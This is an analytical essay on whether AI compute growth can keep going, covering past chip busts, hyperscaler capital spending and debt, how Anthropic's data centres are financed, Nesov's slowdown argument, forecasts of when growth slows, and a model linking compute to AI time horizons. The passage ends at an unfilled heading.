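During the internet boom, customers waited months for Cisco's network equipment, and some also ordered from its competitors. Cisco committed to buying large amounts of parts to catch up, but then many of those orders disappeared. In the quarter that ended in April 2001, Cisco's sales fell 30% from the previous quarter, to $4.7 billion, and it wrote down $2.25 billion of inventory.

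Nvidia had a smaller bust in 2022. Its gaming cards had been scarce during the pandemic, when people stuck at home and cryptocurrency miners competed for them. In the quarter that ended in July 2022, gaming revenue fell 44% from the quarter before, to $2.04 billion. Total revenue was $6.7 billion, against a forecast of $8.1 billion, and Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for inventory.

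Excess orders were only part of the cause of both busts. Many of Cisco's telecom customers ran out of money, and gamers and miners wanted fewer of Nvidia's cards in 2022. But both companies had shortages shortly before, and both had trusted their orders enough to commit to buying parts they turned out not to need. Nvidia's data center revenue kept growing in 2022, so its bust is weak evidence of what would happen if AI orders fell.

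### Would binding contracts prevent a repeat?

Buyers now have to put money down, which makes excess orders more expensive. Providers typically want about a quarter of a rental contract's value in advance. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs have begun agreeing to prepay more than 20% even on contracts of four years or longer, where such large prepayments used to be unusual. Many memory contracts require customers to pay even if they don't take delivery.

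A duplicate order can still be profitable when it requires a deposit. Suppose a lab can order from two suppliers, each with a 50% chance of delivering on time. Ordering from both raises the lab's chance of getting its chips on time from 50% to 75%. There is a 25% chance that both suppliers deliver on time, in which case the lab cancels one order and loses that deposit. The second order therefore pays off if having the chips on time would earn the lab more than the deposit, which is a quarter of the price. If the lab had to pay for both orders in full and couldn't use or sublet the extra chips, having the chips on time would have to earn it more than the full price of one order.

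Binding contracts should therefore reduce duplicate orders more than deposits do. But if demand fell, customers would have to accept chips they no longer needed, so new capacity could keep growing for a while after use had weakened. The drop would come later, when buyers used up their idle chips before ordering more. Binding orders also hurt Cisco and Nvidia, because both had made firm commitments to suppliers without getting the same from their own customers. An AI lab that signs a five-year contract with a cloud company but sells monthly subscriptions is in a similar position.

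Large contracts can also make demand look bigger than it is without anyone ordering twice. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler rents a cluster from a smaller cloud company and sublets it to an AI lab. Adding the hyperscaler's announced commitment to the lab's counts the same chips twice.

### When efficiency reduces the need for chips

The number of chips needed depends on how much work each unit of computing power can do, as well as on how much AI people use. According to the figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.77 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

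This could either raise or lower demand for compute. It depends on the price elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Let g be the growth in work per unit of compute and ε the elasticity. If providers pass the whole saving on to customers and nothing else changes:

growth in use = g^ε

growth in compute needed = g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

The need for compute rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The first case is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. With g at 1.77, the results are:

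| Elasticity | Growth in use | Growth in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 0.75× |
| 1 | 1.77× | 1.00× |
| 1.5 | 2.35× | 1.33× |

These factors are separate from any growth in demand at constant prices, such as when a better model can do new kinds of work. If demand at constant prices tripled, the compute needed would still grow 2.3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

There is no good estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI. Paid token use rose 79% from October to November 2026 while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If the lower price caused the whole increase, the elasticity was ln(1.79) ÷ −ln(0.61), or about 1.2. If use would have grown 20% without the price drop, the elasticity was about 0.8. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no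 provider changes its prices.

During a shortage, the elasticity matters less. A provider that is turning customers away can use the compute it saves to serve them, so it has no reason to order fewer chips. Efficiency could reduce orders only after the provider has served everyone willing to pay the current price.

How demand would respond after that is less clear. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so customers will keep using them even if rents go much higher. That implies a low price elasticity, so customers might also use little more if prices fell, and efficiency would then reduce the need for chips. Demand would keep up only if lower prices brought in new uses that aren't worth their cost today.

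Keeping the AI chips made over the next two years busy will require a lot of new use. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. A hundred million agents would be about seven for every programmer who now uses AI daily. Some programmers could keep that many busy. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. But those researchers don't pay for the tokens themselves, and most other companies would have to find much more work for agents before they needed so many.

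## How long can the buyers keep paying?

The hyperscalers have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year since 2023. They can probably do so once more in 2027 if they borrow a few hundred billion dollars. To keep up that pace in 2029, they would need more than $2 trillion of outside money that year alone. Lenders are unlikely to provide it unless AI earns far more than it does now.

### Capex since 2022

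Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these totals:

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | – |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

The 2026 figure includes an estimate for the last months of the year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts 2025 capex higher, at nearly $500 billion, probably because it adds new finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. By that measure, the 70% trend leads to $770 billion in 2026.

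The companies' own plans are close to the trend. In late October, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The total for these four, the largest spenders, is up to about $740 billion. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to spend up to $88 billion more.

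Total capex fell slightly in 2023, although new AI compute grew about sixfold that year. The hyperscalers must have paid for many of their AI chips by spending less on other things. The financial data company FactSet (2026) estimates that processors and servers took about 43% of capex in 2022 and will take about 60% in 2026. Spending on computing hardware therefore grew about 9% a year faster than total capex. Buildings and power connections will always take part of the budget, so this extra growth can't last much longer.

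### If the trend continued to 2030

The table starts from capex of $740 billion in 2026 and extends two trends that Epoch AI measured from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing, grew about 23%. Epoch AI expected capex to catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, so the table sets them equal that year. The debt column starts from the roughly $700 billion that FactSet reports for the five hyperscalers and adds each year's gap between capex and operating cash flow. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

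| Year | Capex | Operating cash flow | Shortfall | Debt at year's end | Capex as share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 740 | 740 | 0 | 700 | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 1,260 | 910 | 350 | 1,050 | 1.0% |
| 2028 | 2,140 | 1,120 | 1,020 | 2,070 | 1.6% |
| 2029 | 3,640 | 1,380 | 2,260 | 4,330 | 2.6% |
| 2030 | 6,180 | 1,690 | 4,490 | 8,820 | 4.2% |

The last column assumes world output of $120 trillion in 2026, growing 5% a year in dollars. The table mixes figures for four and five companies. It also leaves out dividends, share buybacks and interest, which would make the shortfall larger. Faster growth in AI profits would reduce it.

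Debt would become a problem before world output does. Countries have invested more than 4% of output in a single technology before, with railways the usual example. According to FactSet, the four strongest hyperscalers would risk a lower credit rating if their debt, minus cash, reached 1 to 1.5 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If operating cash flow stands in for those earnings, debt in the table is 1.15 times earnings at the end of 2027 and 1.85 times at the end of 2028. So the companies could stay on trend through 2027 without much trouble, but would probably lose their high ratings during 2028, which would make borrowing more expensive but not impossible.

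Financial analysts don't expect the trend to last that long. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is for spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year after that until 2030. Goldman Sachs expects four companies to spend more than $5 trillion through the end of the decade, according to investingLive (2026), while the table's capex column adds up to $14 trillion.

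If the consensus is right, spending on AI will stop growing in 2028, and new compute will then grow by perhaps 30% to 40% a year.

But the analysts have a poor record. Their consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, The Next Web (2026) reports, although some of that increase went to more expensive memory rather than more chips. Forecasts for 2029 and 2030 also get much less attention than those for next year, so a flat line may mean only that nobody has a strong view.

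### What faster compute growth would cost

Spending has had to grow only 1.7-fold a year to deliver 2.5-fold growth in compute, because price-performance has recently improved unusually fast. At gains of 30% to 40% a year, which are closer to the long-run rate, the bill rises faster:

| Growth in new compute | Spending growth if price-performance gains 30% | Spending growth if it gains 40% | Capex in 2030, from $740 billion in 2026 |
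|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 1.92× | 1.79× | $7.5–10 trillion |
| 4× a year | 3.08× | 2.86× | $49–66 trillion |

OpenAI achieved roughly fourfold compute growth in 2024 and 2025, partly by using a larger share of the world's chips. For the whole world to match that growth until 2030, capital spending would have to reach between a third and almost half of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

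Even 2.5-fold growth looks hard to pay for after 2028. Buyers other than the hyperscalers could take on part of the bill, but most are smaller and have weaker credit.

### From cash to borrowed money

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for nearly everything out of their operating cash flow. Capex took 41% of it in 2023, and the investment bank Jefferies expected it to take 92% in 2026, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). When free cash flow, which is what is left after capex, turns negative, a company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

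Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than Epoch AI's trend lines implied. The trend lines put the change in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, but both companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. So did Amazon and SpaceX. Of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez compared, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow. A single quarter can be misleading, since Amazon collects much of its cash around Christmas. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before the others' did, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028.

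All five hyperscalers still report growing profits, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its useful life. FactSet estimates that the hyperscalers will spend $380 billion on processors and servers in 2026. Spreading that cost over six years reduces profits by $63 billion a year, and spreading it over four reduces them by $95 billion. Most hyperscalers assume five or six years, but the investor Michael Burry argues that three or four is more realistic. For now, the rents and resale prices of old chips support the longer estimate. But they are high partly because chips are scarce, and a glut would lower them when the companies most needed the profits.

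Borrowing has grown quickly to fill the gap. New debt equaled 9% of capex in the hyperscalers' 2024 fiscal year and 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet. Amazon recently sold $25 billion of bonds, and investors offered to buy 2.5 times that amount, compared with 3.2 times at its March sale. Demand was a little weaker but still ample. Oracle, which borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, is in a worse position. In July 2026 S&P cut its credit rating to the lowest investment grade.

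Companies can also sell new shares. Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion share sale in June 2026, the largest ever by a listed company. About $45 billion was for general purposes such as capital spending on AI, and most of the rest was to pay taxes on employees' stock awards.

### Commitments for up to 30 years

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started, some of them lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta has committed more than $800 billion.

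The $3 trillion in commitments equals about four years of capex at the 2026 level, but it isn't a schedule of data center spending. Some of it pays for other things, such as content for Alphabet and Amazon. The companies also report commitments differently, and IT之家 notes that the total excludes existing leases and debt.

A hyperscaler can lease a data center instead of paying to build it. Another company builds it, usually with loans from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of through a bank or the bond market. The hyperscaler then pays rent for 10 or 20 years. These leases keep capex low today, so the capex trend understates how much the expansion costs.

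Long leases could also force a company to cut chip spending by a larger percentage than its total spending. Suppose a company spends $60 of every $100 on chips and $40 on buildings and power, and must cut the total by 20%. If contracts fix the $40, chip spending falls by a third, from $60 to $40, which is enough to stop new compute from growing even if price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate. Chip orders are binding too, but they cover a few years at most, and a company that skips one generation can buy the next.

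### Suppliers that guarantee their customers' debts

Anthropic's expansion shows how lenders can finance data centers that a young company could not afford itself. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind these plans. Lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

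Most of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips. A company set up for this one purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by the fund manager Apollo. It buys the chips in about 16 stages as they arrive, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the loans with the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

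Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The 2.75-percentage-point gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders without that promise are also repaid last in a default. Still, they lent the $4.5 billion with only Anthropic's rent and some used chips as security.

The data centers are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, and Google covers part of the losses if the company that rents them for Anthropic stops paying. Google gains from the deal because it supplies the chips and, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) notes, has invested in Anthropic.

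Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs' compute. That seems right for the next year or two. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first in a program for more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. The first deal cost about $35 billion for a little over one gigawatt, so the whole program could need around $700 billion, almost as much as the four largest hyperscalers will spend in 2026. Nobody has yet shown that private credit can supply that much for AI, and the existing loans have had little time to default.

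The guarantees also concentrate risk. If Anthropic ran into financial trouble, Broadcom would lose a large customer and have to pay out on its guarantee in the same year. The chips that secure the loans would be put up for sale when other AI companies were probably cutting back too. Guarantees make borrowing cheaper in good years, but they offer little protection if demand for AI falls as a whole.

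### Revenue against spending

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It also cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers are spending nearly four times that much on capex, though some of this spending supports advertising and ordinary cloud services, and all of it should earn money for several years.

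A payback calculation is a fairer comparison. Suppose the buyers want their money back within five years, and half of each dollar of revenue is left after power, staff and other running costs. Ignoring interest, the $740 billion spent in 2026 requires $296 billion of revenue a year. If capex kept growing 70% a year, everything bought from 2026 to 2030 would require about $5.6 trillion a year. AI revenue would have to grow 2.3-fold every year to reach that from $200 billion in four years.

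Anthropic has recently been growing at about that speed. Its annualized revenue rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is 25% in three months, or 2.4-fold a year, whereas its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The payback calculation works if the whole industry grows until 2030 at the current pace of its fastest-growing large company, which would be hard even for Anthropic, given how much its growth has already slowed.

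The labs barely cover their costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and compute cost almost $10 billion. About half of that went on short-term rentals, which suggests that Anthropic would rather lose money for a quarter than turn customers away.

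OpenAI is further from breaking even than Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but its annualized revenue had only just passed $40 billion in August. Its loss grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Comparisons between the two labs are a little unfair to OpenAI because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and OpenAI books only its own share.

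The cloud companies' AI sales are also growing quickly. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year by mid-2026, up 123%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Google Cloud's revenue grew 63% in the year to the first quarter, to $20 billion a quarter, and it had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work. But Google Cloud's revenue includes rent from Anthropic, so adding it to Anthropic's own sales would count some dollars twice. FactSet warns that the hyperscalers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers.

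Anthropic alone has promised to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Half of that, $451.6 billion, comes due by the end of 2030, or just over $100 billion a year. If compute keeps taking the same share of its revenue as in the third quarter, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $180 billion a year to pay for it. That is 2.2 times its October revenue rate, and at its current pace of growth it would get there within a year. If its revenue stopped growing in 2027 at, say, $120 billion a year, it would probably have to renegotiate, and some of the $460 billion and similar sums would be worth less than the hyperscalers had told their lenders.

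### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from the cost of a single training system, the group of chips that trains one frontier model. The table gives his figures in terms of H100s. The last two rows continue the cost trend.

| Year | Training system | Equivalent in H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 7,200 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4–5 billion |
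| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | about 1.1 million | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | On trend | about 15 million | $140 billion |
| 2030 | On trend | – | $770 billion |

The computing power of these systems grew about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because spending grew 2.35-fold a year. The rest came from price-performance, which grew about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov thought one company could just about pay $140 billion in 2028. He did not think anyone would pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

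Once spending stops growing, training systems grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which is 1.4-fold a year. They grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold would take nearly 23 years (ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4)), until about 2050, or three to four times as long.

One reader of the essay objected that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink in a slowdown, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut in the cost of a system would shorten the 23 years by less than three. If margins shrank early, the cheaper chips would add to growth before 2029 and make the later slowdown look sharper.

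Another reader estimated growth from chip supply instead of spending. If chip output grows 1.3-fold a year and each chip improves 1.2-fold a year, compute grows about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, compared with Nesov's 1.4-fold. Nesov accepted a similar figure after looking at the largest projects of the internet boom. Those projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later a hyperscaler could afford to spend three or four times as much every year. If AI spending rises equally slowly after 2029, the second 2,000-fold increase in compute comes around 2045.

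An objection in the other direction was that price-performance might improve more slowly than 1.4-fold if chip makers' sales stopped growing, because the research budgets that drive chip improvements would stop growing too. Nesov agreed that this would worsen the slowdown, but noted that chip research takes years to pay off, so the boom of the 2020s might still produce better chips in the 2030s.

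Events since 2025 have strengthened the first half of Nesov's argument and weakened the second. He guessed that if AI didn't get much better, the leading companies would earn about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic passed that in 2026. He also thought one AI company might settle into spending about $200 billion on a project every two years. Anthropic's commitments until 2030 come to roughly that amount, though these also cover serving customers. So the $140 billion system looks affordable, and spending could keep multiplying for longer than he assumed. A $770 billion system in 2030 would still cost more than Anthropic has promised to pay for all its compute by then.

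Total world spending has been growing 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.35-fold for a single lab's largest system, so the same strain arrives later for the world as a whole. In the calculation with the debt column, it arrives in 2028 or 2029.

### The telecom boom of 1996 to 2001

The United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, and companies rushed to lay fiber-optic cable. Many believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, although by the end of the decade it was doubling about once a year. American telecom companies' capex peaked in 2000 at a little over 1% of US output, then fell by about half by around 2003. Telecom companies worldwide were left with roughly $1 trillion of debt, and carriers were using less than 5% of the long-distance fiber in the ground. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

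AI spending is already larger relative to the economy than dot-com spending was. According to Epoch AI, AI capex is near $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US output, though companies spend some of it abroad. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the ratio of investment to depreciation, the yearly loss in value of existing equipment, is also above its dot-com peak.

So far, the financing looks healthier than it did in the telecom boom. In 2021, before the AI boom, large American companies held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capex, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. S&P Global concludes that the AI boom does not yet have the telecom boom's fragile financing, and that the main risk is a shift from cash to debt before the investment has earned a return. FactSet's figures show that this shift is well under way, but the largest borrowers are still some of the most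 profitable companies in the world, while many of the companies that laid fiber had never made a profit.

The resemblance to the telecom boom is strongest among some suppliers and the more indebted cloud companies. Telecom equipment makers in the 1990s lent customers the money to buy their products. Lucent, the largest in America, had promised about $8 billion of such loans by 2000 and lost heavily when the borrowers failed. Broadcom guarantees loans instead of making them, but its guarantees of up to $29 billion expose it to the same kind of loss. Oracle and the smaller cloud companies resemble the telecom builders more than Microsoft does, because they borrow heavily to serve a few customers that don't yet earn a steady profit.

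Most of the fiber that carriers laid went unused from the start, while in 2026 AI companies rented almost every chip they could find. Fiber also stays useful for decades, and better equipment at its ends kept raising the amount of data each strand could carry, so carriers did not need to lay more for years. AI chips last three to six years, so buyers who stopped ordering would have to start again much sooner, if only to replace the chips they had.

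If AI spending fell as fast as telecom spending did, it would drop about 21% a year for three years. With price-performance improving 30% to 40% a year, new AI compute would still grow 3% to 11% a year, which is close to a stall. But spending could fall less evenly. If it dropped 40% in one year, new compute would shrink by 16% to 22% that year, and by more if long leases forced companies to make most of the cuts in their chip orders.

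## When do forecasts put the slowdown, and what would it do to AI progress?

Most forecasters who give a date expect the growth of AI compute to slow between 2027 and 2029, though some mean one lab's compute and others mean the whole world's. Forecasters have mostly been too cautious in this boom. If spending on AI chips went flat in 2028, the installed stock would still grow about 1.8-fold that year. AI models would keep improving, though probably more slowly, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

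### What is supposed to slow, and when

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is based on OpenAI's spending projections, which became public in September 2025. The newest forecast in the table is from WSTS, the chip industry's statistics body, as reported in EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

| Forecast | What slows | When | How much | Main assumption |
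|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and Ho, 2025 | OpenAI's compute | Gradually, until 2035 | From 2.2-fold a year to 1.5-fold on average | Investors wait for results before each larger step |
| OpenAI's projections, 2025 | OpenAI's compute | From about 2028 | To well below the 2018–2025 trend | OpenAI spends what it projected |
| Nesov, 2025 | The largest training system | After 2028 | From 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold | Nobody pays $770 billion for one system |
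| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The leading labs' compute | Within a few years | To the growth rate of world AI compute | The labs run out of other users' chips to rent |
| TSMC's reported plans, 2026 | Packaging capacity | 2027 and 2028 | From 1.9-fold in 2026 to 1.7-fold, then 1.4-fold | TSMC doesn't raise its plans again |
| Analysts' consensus, 2026 | Hyperscaler capex | 2028 | From 87% growth in 2026 to almost none | None given |
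| WSTS, December 2026 | World chip sales | 2027 | From more than doubling in 2026 to 44% growth | AI investment continues |

None of these forecasters expects a stall. The analysts come closest, but even with flat capex, better chips would keep new capacity growing.

Many of the dates fall around 2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nesov, Edelman and Ho, and Epoch AI all doubt that investors will keep multiplying their spending, so a mistake about that would affect all their forecasts. OpenAI's projections may also be out of date, because the company made them before 2026, when its combined revenue with Anthropic more than tripled in eight months.

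### Chip sales in 2027

In June 2026, WSTS expected world chip sales of about $1.5 trillion in 2026 and close to $1.9 trillion in 2027 (Huang, 2026, *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030*). An August forecast was nearly the same (IANS, 2026, *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027*). By December, WSTS had raised its forecasts to $1.8 trillion for 2026 and $2.6 trillion for 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion*).

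Much of this growth comes from higher memory prices, which don't add AI compute. WSTS expects memory sales to rise 345% in 2026, to just over $1 trillion, while sales of logic chips, which include processors, rise 55% to $464.5 billion. Logic sales are therefore a better guide to AI compute, although they also include phone and PC processors. WSTS expects logic sales to grow 48.7% in 2027, a little less than in 2026.

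The forecasts for 2027 are hard to reconcile. WSTS expects chip sales to rise by almost $800 billion that year, while the analysts' consensus is that hyperscaler capex will rise by about $320 billion. Even if the hyperscalers spent all of that increase on chips, other buyers would have to spend about $470 billion more than in 2026. Phone makers can't contribute much of that, since IDC expects their revenue to grow by only 1.9%. Either the analysts are underestimating capex again, or WSTS is assuming memory prices that buyers won't pay.

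### How earlier forecasts did

In August 2024 Omdia predicted that sales of AI chips for data centers would reach $78 billion that year and $151 billion in 2029, with growth slowing sharply after 2026. Nvidia alone reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026. That figure includes other products, such as gaming cards, and is about three quarters of what Omdia expected the whole market to sell in all of 2029.

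EP&T Magazine's *AI data centre chip demand to reach $151B in 2029* gives Omdia's reasons. Omdia argued that the largest AI models had not grown since January 2021 and that models of a given size were becoming more efficient, which would hold back investment. It also expected more users and applications to increase demand for inference chips, and Google's TPUs to take market share from Nvidia. Omdia was right about inference and TPUs but badly underestimated how much they would add to sales. Its date for the slowdown could still prove correct, since 2027 is still ahead. Omdia has since become much more optimistic. By August 2026 it expected total chip revenue to grow 94.1% that year, Cyprus Mail reports.

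| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataquest: world chip sales in 2001 | October 2000 | 27.5% growth | Sales fell 32% |
| Omdia: AI data center chips | August 2024 | $151 billion in 2029 | Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026 |
| Analysts: hyperscaler capex in 2026 | January 2026 | $485 billion | Analysts raised it to $730 billion by July |
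| WSTS: world chip sales in 2027 | June 2026 | $1.9 trillion | WSTS raised it to $2.6 trillion by December |
| SEMI executive: world chip sales | August 2026 | Over $2 trillion by 2030 | WSTS now expects this in 2027 |

The last forecast comes from Focus Taiwan's *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026). Three months later, WSTS forecast that the market would pass US$2 trillion three years sooner.

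All the forecasts from the current boom were too low, and the one from the end of the internet boom was far too high. Forecasters who adjust slowly to events make both errors, because they underestimate a boom while it lasts and then miss its end. The errors since 2024 are therefore a good reason to expect 2027 to exceed the forecasts if the boom continues, but they don't help predict whether it will.

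Recent estimates of training compute have been too high. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for its Opus 4 models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about the disclosure, he cut his estimate of the hardware used to train them from 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

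Nesov also cut his forecast for training a leading 2027 model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 operations. The old figure counted 8-bit operations and the new one counts 16-bit operations, which Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times more slowly, so both figures correspond to about the same number of chips running for the same time.

### Three paths from the end of 2027

Suppose the installed stock is 100 units at the end of 2027 and buyers added 60 of them that year, as they would under steady 2.5-fold annual growth. The table compares what happens if that growth continues, if spending stops growing while price-performance rises 1.35-fold a year, and if new capacity falls 30% in 2028 and stays at that level in 2029.

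| Path | New capacity, 2028 and 2029 | Stock at end of 2028 | Stock at end of 2029 | Growth of the stock | Growth if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 150, 375 | 250 | 625 | 2.5×, then 2.5× | 2.5×, then 2.5× |
| Spending goes flat | 81, 109 | 181 | 290 | 1.8×, then 1.6× | 1.8×, then 1.5× |
| New capacity falls 30% | 42, 42 | 142 | 184 | 1.4×, then 1.3× | 1.3×, then 1.1× |

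The analysts' consensus implies roughly flat spending from 2028 on. With flat spending, the world would have less than half as much compute by the end of 2029 as it would have had with continued growth. It would be about 10 months behind, because continued growth would have brought the compute stock to 290 by early 2029. If spending also stayed flat in 2030, the stock would grow 1.5-fold that year.

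A 30% fall in new capacity is a much more severe case. With price-performance still improving 1.35-fold, spending would have to drop by 48% in one year. American telecom companies cut their capex by about that much after 2000, but over about three years. A halt to production in Taiwan could also reduce new capacity by 30%, whatever buyers wanted to spend. By the end of 2029 the stock would be 16 months behind.

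Recovery from such a fall would take time. If new capacity returned to 2.5-fold growth in 2030, it would rise from 42 units to 105. The stock would grow 1.6-fold that year, to 289 units, about the level it would have reached a year earlier if spending had stayed flat.

Chip retirement has little effect in the first year and more after that. The last column assumes that every chip lasts three years, the short end of Epoch AI's range of three to six. On that assumption, if new capacity stayed at 42 units through 2030, the stock would shrink by an eighth in 2030, because the many chips bought in 2027 would all wear out. If chips lasted five years, growth in 2028 and 2029 would be almost the same as with no retirement.

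The first year of flat spending might have little effect on a leading lab. If the lab's share of the world's compute were still rising by a third each year, its own compute would grow 2.4-fold in 2028.

### A model of AI progress and compute

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate over those years. Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model to estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons.

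Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used to train a model, E the compute used for experiments, and A a multiplier for better algorithms. If A doubles, the same chips train a model as good as twice as many chips would have trained before. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on training compute and algorithms. The second is a standard economic model of research, in which progress in algorithms depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

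Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If compute for experiments grows at a constant rate, algorithms settle at the rate that keeps this ratio constant. Writing g for a growth rate, that means:

g(A) = (λ ÷ β) × g(E)

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments both grow at the same rate g, then:

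g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A)) = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If it remains constant, the growth rate of time horizons will stay proportional to that of compute. If a lab's compute then grew 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold, both continuous growth rates would halve, and its time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

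Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With these values, time horizons grow 0.89 times as fast as compute. For time horizons to double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year, compute would have to grow 3.8-fold a year. That is within the historical range of three- to fourfold a year that *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the same trend, takes from their work.

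### The test on Llama and Qwen

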